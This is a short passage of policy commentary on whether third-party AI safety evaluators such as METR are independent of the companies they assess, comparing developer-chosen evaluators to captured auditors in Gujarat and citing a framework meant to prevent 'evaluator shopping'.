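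Critics have a stronger point about the evaluators. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei has suggested as an evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an evaluator without such ties may go easy on a company that can replace it, as auditors in Gujarat did. Anthropic's own framework would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A law that instead let each developer hire its own evaluator would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.
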